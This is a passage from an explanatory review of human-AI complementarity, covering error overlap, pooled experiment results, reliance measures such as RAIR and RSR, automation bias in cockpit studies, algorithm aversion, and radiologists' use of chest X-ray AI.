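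The overlap between two sets of errors can also be expressed as a correlation, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. It is about 0.14 in the first column of the doctor's example and 0.63 in the second. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) proposes a threshold for this correlation above which no method of combining two answers and their confidence levels could achieve complementarity. Its simple formula holds only when both parties do little better than guess, so it is unsuitable for judging real systems. The paper gives a threshold of 0.8 for two parties who are each 80% accurate, but the formula produces 3.2, and no correlation can exceed 1. The weaker claim that overlapping errors leave less to gain follows from the arithmetic alone.

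### Different information and different abilities

Adding a partner can at most remove all the errors that the better party makes alone. Hemmer and colleagues call this maximum the complementarity potential. In the first column of the doctor's example, it is the AI's 15 errors. The doctor already has the right answer for ten of these, so the pair could remove them by choosing the doctor's answer. Hemmer and colleagues call these ten the inherent part of the potential and the other five the collaborative part. To remove those five, the pair would have to reach an answer that neither had given.

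On a yes-or-no question, a person and an AI can reach a new answer only by abandoning one on which they both agree. In the colorectal data above, the endoscopists did this in 418 readings and were right to do so in 245 of them. New answers are easier to reach when there are more than two possibilities. A radiologist might suspect a malignant tumour where the AI finds no cancer, then study the region the AI relied on and realize that the tumour is benign. Numerical estimates make it easier still. If one values a house at $600,000 and the other at $800,000, and it is worth $700,000, their average is better than either estimate.

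This distinction explains a result in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, 2026), which proves that a pair can never achieve complementarity by choosing between its members' answers. The paper compares the pair with perfect case-by-case selection, which no method of choosing between the two answers can beat. In the doctor's example, the pair would have to beat 95 instead of 85, so a pair that scored 90 would fail Ferrario's test and pass the usual one.

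Inherent potential exists because people and AI systems make different mistakes, which Hemmer and colleagues trace to differences in information and ability. A program that reads X-rays has only the image, while the radiologist can also talk to the patient and look up their history. Even with the same information, a person and an AI can reach different answers because their abilities differ. An AI can pick up small variations in huge amounts of data, while people can learn a task from a few examples and draw on what they know of the physical and social world.

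Hemmer and colleagues tested each source in an experiment. To test information, they trained a model to predict house prices from the address, the size and the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. Participants valued 15 houses, saw the model's prediction for each and then gave a final figure. A randomly chosen half also saw a photograph of each house, which the model did not have. The table gives the average error for the 101 people whose data the researchers kept.

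| | Without photograph | With photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| AI alone | $163,080 | $163,080 |
| Pair | $160,095 | $148,009 |

When people had the photograph, the pair's error was about 9% below the AI's, but without it the pair's lead over the AI was too small to distinguish from chance. People with the photograph were still much less accurate than the AI when they worked alone, so a person can improve on a more accurate system by having information that the system does not use. But participants captured only 45% of the inherent potential, which is the improvement they could have made by leaning towards the better estimate.

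The second experiment varied which pictures the AI was good at. Participants identified objects in 15 distorted pictures with one of two AI systems. Each system was wrong on about 27% of these pictures, but the researchers had trained one, the complementary system, to do well on pictures that people find hard. People alone were wrong about 30% of the time. People working with the ordinary system were wrong 24.7% of the time, and those working with the complementary system were wrong 14.6% of the time.

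The complementary system was worse across the full set of test pictures, with an error rate of 34% against 27%, but the researchers chose the 15 pictures so that the two systems would score equally. The experiment therefore shows that two systems with the same score can differ greatly as partners, but not that the weaker system would have been the better partner on all the pictures.

### Combining answers by calculation

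A statistical model can combine a person's answer with an AI's, so the person doesn't have to. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) built a model that computes a joint answer from the two answers and how confident the person and the AI each are. Bayesian models update the probability of each possible answer as evidence comes in.

A much simplified version shows why confidence matters. Suppose a disease is as likely to be present as absent. The AI puts the chance that it is present at 60%, and a doctor puts it at 10%. If their evidence is independent, one can multiply the odds:

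$$\frac{0.6}{0.4} \times \frac{0.1}{0.9} = \frac{1}{6}$$

Odds of 1 to 6 are a probability of about 14%, so the joint answer is that the disease is absent. This matches the doctor's judgment because the doctor was more confident than the AI. If the AI had been 95% confident, the odds would have been about 2 to 1 that the disease was present.

The multiplication goes wrong if the doctor and the AI rely on the same clue, because it then counts the clue twice. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* lists calibration as the first condition for complementarity, meaning that answers someone gives with more confidence should more often be right. People and programs also express confidence differently. A doctor may say "fairly sure" where a program reports 0.83. Steyvers and colleagues built these differences into their model.

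Campagner and colleagues object that Bayesian models of this kind often depend on strong assumptions, such as normally distributed confidence, and are less useful where those assumptions fail. A hospital may also not want a formula to determine the final decision, with the doctor's judgment as one of its inputs, even if the results are better.

### What experiments found on average

In most experiments, the person makes the final choice. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest summary of such experiments for the years before chatbots became common. It pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, including only experiments that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the pair.

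To put different tasks on one scale, they used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points.

| Comparison | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against the person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
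| – decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| – creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| – where the person alone did better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| – where the AI alone did better than the person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI advice therefore helped people considerably, but on average the two together did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better at the task. Publication bias is unlikely to explain this negative result, because journals are more likely to publish successes than failures, which would have pushed the average up.

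In decision tasks, people choose from a fixed set of options, while in creation tasks they produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people and AI together do better on creation tasks because people can supply the ideas and the AI can do the routine filling-in. Only 34 results came from creation tasks, and their average effect is not reliably above zero, although it is reliably higher than the average for decision tasks.

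The largest difference was between cases where the person was better alone and cases where the AI was. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments on different tasks that used the same design, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AI systems. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI.

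Part of the pattern probably has a simpler cause, which is that the person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems and could stick to their own answer. Someone who always did so would score the same as a person working alone. With the birds, that would have matched the better solo score, but with the reviews it would have fallen 18 points short. This does not explain how the pair reached 90% on the birds, which took skill in choosing between the person's answer and the AI's.

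The averages are also a poor guide to any particular system. About 98% of the variation among the results reflected real differences between experiments rather than sampling error, and the factors that Vaccaro and colleagues examined explain only some of it. The participants ranged from doctors to students and online workers. The tasks researchers chose to study may not resemble those for which hospitals and banks use AI.

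Two popular remedies, having the AI explain its advice and having it display its confidence, made no significant difference on average to how well pairs did. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyzed the same 74 papers and offers a reason. Most of the experiments never gave participants feedback on how their decisions turned out, so they had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. Pairs tended to beat whichever of the person or the AI did better alone when participants received both explanations and feedback, and to fall short when they received explanations without feedback. This comparison is between different experiments, so it can't establish that feedback caused the improvement, but an experiment that gave feedback to randomly chosen participants could.

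### Evidence since 2023

Vaccaro and colleagues' experiments mostly used older kinds of AI than the language models people consult today. The later experiments hint at improvement. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on people who supervise AI, when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023, people and AI together no longer did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

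The newest figures do not continue that trend. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automatically updated follow-up by the same research group, puts the pair at +0.53 against the person alone and −0.35 against the better of the two. The confidence intervals overlap with those of 2024, so the figures do not show that pairs have got worse, but there is no sign that better AI has made complementarity the normal result. The first figure comes from 1,955 results and the second from only 171. More than 90% of the results could show augmentation but not complementarity, because nobody had measured the AI alone.

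Individual experiments do report complementarity. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports a classroom experiment in which 69 participants ordered stock for a shop in a game. They had to guess future demand, and some orders arrived late or never. The score was profit as a share of what a shop would earn if it met all demand and had nothing left over. Each participant managed up to three products, with a different form of help for each.

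| Who decided | Average score |
|---|---|
| A conventional ordering formula | 0.376 |
| A person who saw the formula's recommendation | 0.466 |
| An LLM that saw the formula's recommendation | 0.482 |
| The LLM, with guidance from a person every four periods | 0.464 |
| A person who saw both recommendations and the LLM's reasons | 0.534 |

Baek and colleagues compare the pair's 0.534 with 0.484, their estimate for the better of the "human-only" and "AI-only" conditions, and report a gain of about 10%. But people in the "human-only" condition saw the formula's recommendation. Baek and colleagues chose this baseline because many companies already work this way. The experiment therefore shows what an LLM adds to existing practice, but it did not test complementarity against an unaided person.

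Nobody measured how well people do without the formula, and the omission could matter in either direction. The formula may have helped people with the calculations, or it may have lowered their score, since it was the weakest decision-maker in the table. The conclusion would fail only if unaided people scored at least 0.534, which seems unlikely because that is well above the 0.466 they scored with the formula.

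Performance also depended on how people and the LLM divided the work. People who read the LLM's reasons and then made each order themselves did much better than those who gave the LLM occasional guidance, who did no better than the LLM alone. The people who made the orders helped most when something unusual happened. For example, the LLM sometimes kept counting a missing order as on its way, and participants noticed and ordered more.

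A group average can also show complementarity when no individual has achieved it. For example, two managers might score 60 and 90 alone, and an AI might score 80. If the weaker manager follows the AI's advice and the stronger one ignores it, they score 80 and 90. Their average rises from 75 to 85, which is also above the AI's 80, but neither manager has scored higher than the better of their own original score and the AI's.

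To find out whether this had happened, Baek and colleagues needed to compare each person with and without the LLM on the same product, but each person had played each product only once. They got round this with a lower limit. Let *A(t)* be the share of people for whom the better of their own score and the AI's is at most *t*, and let *B(t)* be the share of people with the LLM's help who score at most *t*. Then

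$$\text{share of people who gain} \;\ge\; \max_t\,\big[A(t) - B(t)\big]$$

If 70% of people in the first group score 0.5 or less and only 30% in the second do, at least 40% of people must have gained. For the three products, these lower limits were 60%, 30% and 36%, with wide margins of error. So some participants seem to have beaten both the LLM and their own unaided performance. The average gain over the better of the two was clearly above zero for only one product, which suggests that other participants did worse than the better of the two, though they may still have done better than they would have without the LLM.

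### Dividing the cases

The person and the AI can also avoid disagreements by working on different cases. Suppose the doctor and the AI from the earlier example see two kinds of patient.

| | Patients | Doctor right | AI right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 60 | 47 | 57 |
| Unusual | 40 | 33 | 28 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 85 |

If the AI takes the routine patients and the doctor the unusual ones, they get 57 + 33 = 90 right. They achieve complementarity without having to resolve any disagreements between them. The doctor also assesses only 40 patients, a considerable advantage over the usual arrangement, in which the doctor assesses all 100 and reads the AI's advice as well. Ferrario and colleagues argue that researchers should take such extra work into account, and should aim for gains that do not require endless monitoring, deliberation or retraining.

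Dividing cases between a person and an AI can outperform both only if the less accurate of the two does better on some identifiable group of cases. Ferrario's paper describes a proof of this by Donahue and colleagues (2022), who assume that the pair's error rate on each group lies between the person's and the AI's. For example, if an AI is at least as accurate as a doctor on every kind of patient, no division of patients between them can beat the AI alone.

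Someone also has to sort the cases before anyone knows the answers. In an approach called learning to defer, the AI system decides which cases to pass to a person. Campagner and colleagues cite work showing that the best way to do this is, in general, too hard to compute, so designers have to use approximations. A more serious problem is that the system keeps the case of an unusual patient who looks routine, so no doctor sees it. A doctor who reviewed every case might notice what was odd about this one.

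Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance. The average effect, compared with the better of the two working alone, was +0.22, but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be a large gain or a substantial loss.

### Whether complementarity lasts

Chess is the best-known example of people and computers doing better together, and people often cite it as a warning that the advantage is temporary. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue, the world champion Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match where both players could consult a computer. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, but this time they drew 3–3. In his 2010 essay *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov wrote that the machines had cancelled out his advantage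 in calculating tactics.

In 2005 an online chess tournament allowed any combination of people and computers. Kasparov reported that strong players with ordinary laptops outplayed Hydra, a specialized chess supercomputer. The winners were two American amateurs who used three computers at once, and Kasparov credited their win to their skill in directing the computers' analysis. This is a plausible case of complementarity in which the method of working together mattered more than the people's strength at chess, though it comes from a single tournament rather than a controlled experiment.

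Chess programs have since become far stronger than any human player, so the results of 2005 are weak evidence of what a person could add to one now. A person can add less as the AI improves. Suppose the AI in the doctor's example improves from 85 to 97 correct answers while the doctor stays at 80. Both might be right in 79 cases, only the doctor in 1, only the AI in 18, and neither in 2. The pair could then get at most one more case right than the AI alone. To benefit at all, the doctor would have to find that case among the 19 disagreements and accept the AI's answer in the other 18.

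How quickly this happens depends on where the person's contribution comes from. If it comes from ability, a better system can take it over. Baek and colleagues concluded that people improved on the LLM by using the same kind of reasoning it used, such as noticing a change in demand. People would have less to add to an LLM that always detected missing orders. A formula can also supply an ability that an LLM lacks. When Baek and colleagues ran 1,320 versions of the inventory problem without people, the formula scored 0.445, the LLM 0.494, and the LLM with the formula's recommendation 0.538.

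A person's contribution should last longer when it comes from information the AI lacks. A model that predicts house prices from the number of bedrooms can't detect from those figures that a house is falling down, however good its predictions become. A photograph could show the damage, but current AI systems can process photographs too. The person's advantage then lasts only for information that nobody has recorded, such as something a patient mentions on the way out of the room, or that the institution can't or won't give the system.

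Complementarity can therefore disappear from one task and remain in another that uses the same AI. It can also disappear unnoticed. A hospital that compares its doctors only with their earlier performance without the AI will go on seeing augmentation long after the AI alone would have done better. Updates can also undermine complementarity, because a doctor who has learned where one version goes wrong may keep overriding the AI in those cases after the developer has fixed the fault.

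## Following AI advice too much or too little

A person who receives AI advice can adopt it, adjust their own answer towards it, or reject it. Researchers call this behaviour reliance and distinguish it from trust, which is an attitude. A pilot may distrust an autopilot but still use it because the airline requires it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who said they relied more on an AI system followed its advice more often, but the correlation was only 0.425. Self-reported reliance therefore accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they followed the advice, so a questionnaire about trust is a weak guide to how staff use a system.

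Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. According to *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), one common definition of appropriate reliance is agreeing with the AI when it is right and disagreeing when it is wrong. Nobody can do this every time without already knowing the answers. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, instead treat appropriate reliance as a matter of how well people can tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference.

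### Why the rate of following advice is a poor measure

In the earlier example, the AI is right in 85 of 100 cases and the doctor in 80. They disagree in 25 cases, and the AI is right in 15 of those. Suppose two such doctors each follow the AI in 20 of the 25 disagreements.

| | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI | 20 | 20 |
| – and the AI was right | 13 | 12 |
| Kept their own answer | 5 | 5 |
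| – and the doctor was right | 3 | 2 |
| Right answers in all 100 cases | 86 | 84 |

Together with the AI, the first doctor scores above the AI's 85 and the second scores below it. Yet two common measures are the same for both doctors. The agreement fraction, the share of final decisions that match the advice, is 95% for both, because they also agreed with the AI from the start in the other 75 cases. The switch fraction, the share of decisions that a person changes after seeing the advice, is 20% for both. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that eight used the agreement fraction and eight used the switch fraction, usually alongside other measures.

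The second doctor did no better than chance. Someone who followed the AI in 20 of the 25 disagreements, chosen at random, would follow correct advice 12 times on average.

Schemmer and colleagues use two rates to distinguish good switches to the AI's answer from bad ones. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often people keep their own answer when they were right at first and the AI was wrong.

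$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{cases in which the person switched to the right answer}}{\text{cases in which only the AI was right at first}}$$

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{cases in which the person kept the right answer}}{\text{cases in which only the person was right at first}}$$

The first doctor has a RAIR of 13 out of 15 (87%) and an RSR of 3 out of 10 (30%). The second has a RAIR of 12 out of 15 (80%) and an RSR of 2 out of 10 (20%). A person who follows advice with a fixed probability *p*, whatever its quality, has on average a RAIR of *p* and an RSR of 1 − *p*, so the two rates add up to 1. The second doctor's rates also add up to 1, while the first doctor's add up to about 1.17, which suggests some ability to tell good advice from bad.

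A doctor who has some ability to tell good advice from bad may still do worse than the AI alone. With a RAIR of 80% and an RSR of 25%, the doctor does better than chance but would average 84.5 right answers, half a case below the AI alone. On average, unnecessary overrides would lose 3 of the 15 cases in which only the AI is right, while correct overrides would gain 2.5 of the 10 in which only the doctor is right.

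Older studies usually counted over-reliance and under-reliance from the final decision alone, without asking what the person had thought beforehand. Under Raees and Papangelis's scheme for yes-or-no questions, every correct final answer then counts as appropriate reliance, so the measure is identical to accuracy. The five cases in which the doctor and the AI made the same mistake also count as over-reliance, although the advice changed nothing. RAIR and RSR leave out cases of initial agreement, but researchers can calculate these measures only if participants answer before they see the advice. Twenty of the 22 experiments used that order. Answering first may itself affect the results, since the veterinary radiologists who had to diagnose first rarely revised their diagnosis.

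### Errors of commission and omission

Research on over-reliance began in aviation, with cockpit systems that detect faults and recommend actions. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of highly automated aircraft in simulated flights where the automation sometimes failed. They used the term "automation bias" for errors people make when they treat an automated cue as a substitute for looking for information themselves. People make an error of commission when they follow a wrong instruction from the system, and an error of omission when they miss a problem because the system did not alert them to it.

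*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that measured both errors. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press a button when a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Of 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, missed six and gave the wrong instruction for six. The experimenters told participants that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

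| Events | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid missed | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 for which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The figure of "about 6" is the total minus the other results. The aid improved overall performance because it added 11 correct responses on ordinary events and lost only six on the rest. But people who had almost never missed an event without the aid missed two-fifths of the events it failed to announce, and followed about two-thirds of its wrong instructions. Their overall score with the aid was almost the same as the aid's score of 88, so the experiment showed augmentation with hardly any complementarity.

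These participants underestimated the aid, estimating that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. Those who thought it missed more events made fewer errors of omission, and those who felt it had taken over responsibility for monitoring made more.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, had already described the operator's predicament in industrial process control. Engineers automate the routine work and leave the operator responsible for abnormal conditions. The operator mostly watches a system that seldom fails, then must take over just when something has gone wrong. Bainbridge argued that a more advanced control system may therefore make the human contribution more crucial. The students with the aid were in a mild version of this position, since they were needed for only 12 events in 100 and could not know in advance which ones.

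Failing to watch a system closely enough is often called complacency. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, link automation bias to wrong advice and complacency to missing advice. Parasuraman and Manzey, in their review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), concluded that the two overlap because both depend on attention. Complacency appeared mainly when several tasks competed for people's attention, and it affected experts as well as novices. For example, a person who follows a false alarm may have checked the gauge and trusted the alarm more, or may never have looked at the gauge.

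A second person does not necessarily help. In another experiment, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs and found no significant difference in either kind of error. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction also made no difference, nor did telling participants that they had to verify. Teaching them about the two kinds of error cut errors of commission from an average of 3.84 out of 6 to 2.59, but did not affect errors of omission. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The reduction in commission errors is compatible with that conclusion, because the trained students still followed 43% of the wrong instructions.

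Complacency, anchoring and justified deference can all look like automation bias. Suppose a cockpit system signals an engine fire, but the temperature gauge, which is known to be more reliable, reads normal. A pilot who sees both and shuts down the engine shows automation bias. A pilot who stops checking the gauges on quiet flights because the system usually signals any fault is complacent. Anchoring can happen without a machine, as when a pilot stays too close to a colleague's estimate of the remaining fuel. If the pilot has no gauge and the system has an excellent record, following it is justified deference, even if it turns out to be wrong.

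### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

People can also reject good advice. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five studies in which participants saw forecasts made by an algorithm, a person, both or neither. Participants then chose whether their pay would depend on the algorithm's future forecasts or the person's. Those who had seen the algorithm perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the person. They lost confidence faster in an algorithm than in a person who made the same mistake. This leads to worse choices, because a forecaster that is wrong 20% of the time is better than one that is wrong 30% of the time, even if its mistakes are more memorable.

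In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found in six experiments that lay people followed advice more closely when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from a person. The tasks included estimating a quantity from a picture and forecasting the popularity of songs.

Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation conflict less than their names suggest. In the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants who had not seen the algorithm perform were more willing to choose it, so people may start out well disposed towards algorithms and turn against them after seeing errors. Logg and colleagues found that appreciation was weaker when people chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own than when they chose between an algorithm's estimate and another person's. It was also weaker among experienced forecasters, who relied on the algorithm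 less than lay people did and were less accurate as a result.

Whether people use an algorithm also depends on how much control they keep. Someone may refuse to hand over every forecast but be willing to move their own estimate part of the way towards the algorithm's answer. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, report that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. Allowing modifications makes adoption easier, but it improves decisions only if the modifications are small or well judged.

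Attitudes also vary by subject. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) observe that over a billion people use Google Maps, yet people resist algorithms in medicine and for tasks that seem subjective. *In Praise of Computation* reports that people choosing between a human and an algorithm across varied settings were about equally divided. When they learned something about the algorithm, many moved towards it, but many others did not.

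Professionals who use AI meet several of the conditions for aversion because they are experts, have seen the system fail, and would otherwise use their own judgement. The cockpit experiments suggest that the same people could over-rely on AI in other circumstances. A forecaster who already has an estimate must give up that estimate to follow the algorithm, whereas a busy pilot who follows an alert avoids having to form a view. If this difference explains the two patterns, a doctor might under-rely on advice about a patient they have just examined and over-rely on a program that sorts a long list of test results.

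### What the proposed remedies do

A remedy that only makes people more willing to follow advice will reduce under-reliance but increase over-reliance, and only making them less willing has the opposite effect. Neither raises the sum of RAIR and RSR, which requires helping people see which advice is wrong.

Explanations are supposed to help people rely on AI advice appropriately by exposing bad reasoning. *In Search of Verifiability* found that they had rarely done so and had sometimes made reliance worse. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) cites a meta-analysis in which people decided about equally well with and without explanations, and Vaccaro and colleagues' larger analysis also found no significant benefit. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes earlier work in which people believed long, plausible explanations without examining their accuracy or logic.

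In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations increased appropriate reliance on AI advice but did not help participants tell right advice from wrong. The AI drew on several kinds of data and gave either one combined recommendation or a separate one for each kind. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with combined advice and by 3.8 points with separate advice. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

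Following AI advice more often can by itself raise a score. The second doctor would have got 85 answers right instead of 84 just by accepting the AI's answer in all 25 disagreements. An institution that saw this rise after adding explanations might wrongly conclude that its doctors had become better at catching the AI's errors.

Explanations are more promising when they make an answer easy to check. If an AI proposes a route through a maze, a person can trace the line and see whether it crosses a wall. But a list of the words that led an AI to call a hotel review fake doesn't give the reader a similar way to check the answer. Many experiments used this second type of explanation, which shows how much each feature counted. *In Search of Verifiability* reports that such explanations seldom lead to complementarity.

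Displaying an AI's confidence can help people decide how closely to check its advice, since 60% confidence warrants more scrutiny than 99%. But this helps only if the confidence is well calibrated and people act on it. Raees and Papangelis report that showing the AI's uncertainty had no effect on appropriate reliance in the experiments they reviewed.

Designers can also slow people down with cognitive forcing, or forced reflection, which makes people think before they can accept the advice, for example by imposing a delay or requiring them to give their own answer first. Raees and Papangelis list it among the measures that helped, along with second opinions and greater cognitive effort. *Does More Advice Help?* is less favourable, noting that forcing can reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. It may suit tasks where accepting wrong advice does much more harm than rejecting right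 advice.

The evidence on having people make their own judgment before seeing AI advice is hard to interpret, because in most experiments every participant does this, leaving no comparison to show whether it helps. Findings from these experiments about other remedies may not apply in offices and clinics where the advice is on the screen from the start.

Effort and stakes seem to matter at least as much as the display. Raees and Papangelis describe research in which people over-relied less when a right answer was worth checking for, as with an email to a boss, than when little depended on it, as with judging the mood of a tweet. Difficult tasks and poor first impressions of the system made reliance worse. These findings come mostly from people with little at stake, since 20 of the 22 experiments recruited novices and seven used simulated AI. They are better evidence of how people treat unfamiliar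 advice than of how a specialist uses the same system every day.

### The hundredth case

Suppose a system is right 99% of the time. A person follows its advice 99 times with good results, then follows it a hundredth time, when it is wrong. The hundredth decision is over-reliance by the usual definition, because the person accepted wrong advice, but that does not mean the person was biased.

Suppose a person working alone is right 90% of the time, the system is right 99% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. In 1,000 yes-or-no cases, they will disagree 108 times, and the system will be right in 99 of those disagreements. Someone who always follows the system will make 10 errors, and someone who always keeps their own answer will make 100. If nothing about a case suggests that the system is failing, following it is the better policy, even though it will occasionally lead to an error.

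The person could check the advice against something else, but checking takes time and attention. If *r* is the system's accuracy, *d* the share of its errors that a check would catch, *H* the harm from an error and *c* the cost of a check, checking is worthwhile when

$$(1-r)\,d\,H > c$$

If a system is right 99% of the time and a check catches every error, checking is worthwhile only when the harm from an error outweighs the effort of 100 checks. If each check takes one minute, catching an error takes 100 minutes on average. That time is well spent before shutting down an aircraft engine but wasted when sorting tweets. Researchers can't tell from a single missed error whether someone checked too little, so they have to look at how often the person checks over many cases and how much effort the checks would have taken.

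Researchers also have to consider what else the person knew. To test whether automation bias was really a bias, Skitka wrote scenarios that stated how reliable the automated system and the ordinary gauges each were. If people still follow the system when they know the gauges are more reliable, a lack of information about reliability can't explain their choice.

The flight experiment comes close to meeting that standard. The gauges were on the same screen as the aid, participants knew that the gauges were perfectly accurate, and students without the aid responded correctly to almost all the events that students with it got wrong. The students with the aid also did no better at the joystick task than those without it, so there is no sign that they made up for attending less to the gauges by concentrating more on the joystick.

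A system's good overall record is a weak excuse for following its advice when the case itself contains a warning. A system may be right 99% of the time overall but only half the time on blurred images. A person who knows this and can see that an image is blurred should judge the advice by the lower figure.

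## Radiologists reading images with AI

In laboratory experiments, radiologists have given good AI advice too little weight and have also followed bad advice. Yet studies of breast screening have found that programmes detect more cancers and raise about as many false alarms when radiologists use AI. The experiments and the programmes used AI differently. A typical experiment shows a radiologist the AI's answer for each image and measures whether the diagnosis improves. In the main screening trial, the AI's score also determined how many radiologists read the image.

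### Chest X-rays and patient histories

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues recruited 227 professional radiologists to diagnose past patients of Stanford University's health system from chest X-rays. The figures that follow come from the paper's August 2026 version, but the AI in the study was CheXpert, an academic program from 2019 that gives a probability for each of 14 findings.

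Every radiologist saw the X-rays. The researchers varied whether the radiologists also saw the AI's probabilities, and whether they saw the patient's history, which included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. CheXpert had only the X-ray, but the history can change which diagnosis is likely. A cloudy patch on the lung probably means pneumonia in a patient with a persistent cough, while cancer becomes more likely if there is no cough.

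Most of the radiologists read different patients in each of the four conditions. A group of 33, who worked for a hospital group in Vietnam, read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between sessions so that they would forget their earlier answers. Another 35 read 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. Most chest findings have no definitive test, so the researchers scored answers against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

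The study measured how well the radiologists and the AI ranked patients with a finding above patients without it, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AI scored 0.85, higher than 78% of the radiologists. An ideal statistical combination of a radiologist's answer and the AI's would have scored 0.88, or 0.03 more than the AI alone.

The radiologists did not achieve that gain. When they saw the AI's predictions, their estimates moved 18% closer to the AI's, but their accuracy did not improve significantly on average. Seeing the patient's history did reduce the average distance between their estimates and the specialists' verdict, by 4%.

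On average, the AI had almost no effect because gains and losses cancelled out. Radiologists improved when the AI gave a finding a very low probability, and got worse when the probability was in the middle of the range. The predictions helped radiologists who had been unsure, but led to worse readings from those who had been confident that nothing was there.

### How the radiologists weighted the AI

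To explain these losses, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to the AI's evidence and to their own. The strength of the AI's evidence is its likelihood ratio: how many times more often the AI gives a particular prediction to patients with the disease than to patients without it. In a simplified form, the estimate was

$$\text{final odds} = (\text{own odds})^{0.88} \times (\text{AI's likelihood ratio})^{0.26}$$

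Evidence gets its full weight when its exponent is 1 and no weight when its exponent is 0. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 20% (odds of 1 to 4), and the AI's prediction is nine times as common in patients who have the disease. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the odds should rise to 9 to 4, a probability of 69%. With the estimated weights, the radiologist would put it at only 34%. Agarwal and colleagues call this underweighting "automation neglect", the opposite of automation bias.

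Underweighting the AI's advice reduces its benefit, but it can't explain why the AI made some diagnoses worse. A radiologist who adjusts too little in the right direction still ends up closer to the right answer. The harm came from a second error. Radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence when both they and the AI had drawn on the same X-ray.

Suppose a disease is present in 10% of patients and the AI reports a probability of 30%. Taken alone, the 30% makes the disease more likely. But if the radiologist has already noticed a shadow for which the AI usually reports 60%, the 30% should lower their estimate. A radiologist who treats the 30% as independent of the shadow will raise it instead. In the experiment, radiologists tended to raise their estimates when the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, although correct reasoning would have lowered them on average. The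 researchers estimated that treating the evidence as independent would move the radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction in 22.5% of assessments.

Radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that a finding was absent. This doesn't fit well with another possible explanation, fear of being sued, which could make them willing to add a finding but reluctant to rule one out.

Agarwal and colleagues then calculated whether the AI alone, the radiologist alone or the radiologist with the AI's prediction should decide each case. When the AI predicted with high confidence that a finding was absent, it was more accurate alone than a radiologist who had seen its prediction. When its prediction was uncertain, radiologists working alone were more accurate than the AI, and seeing the prediction made them less accurate. Radiologists also took slightly longer with the AI.

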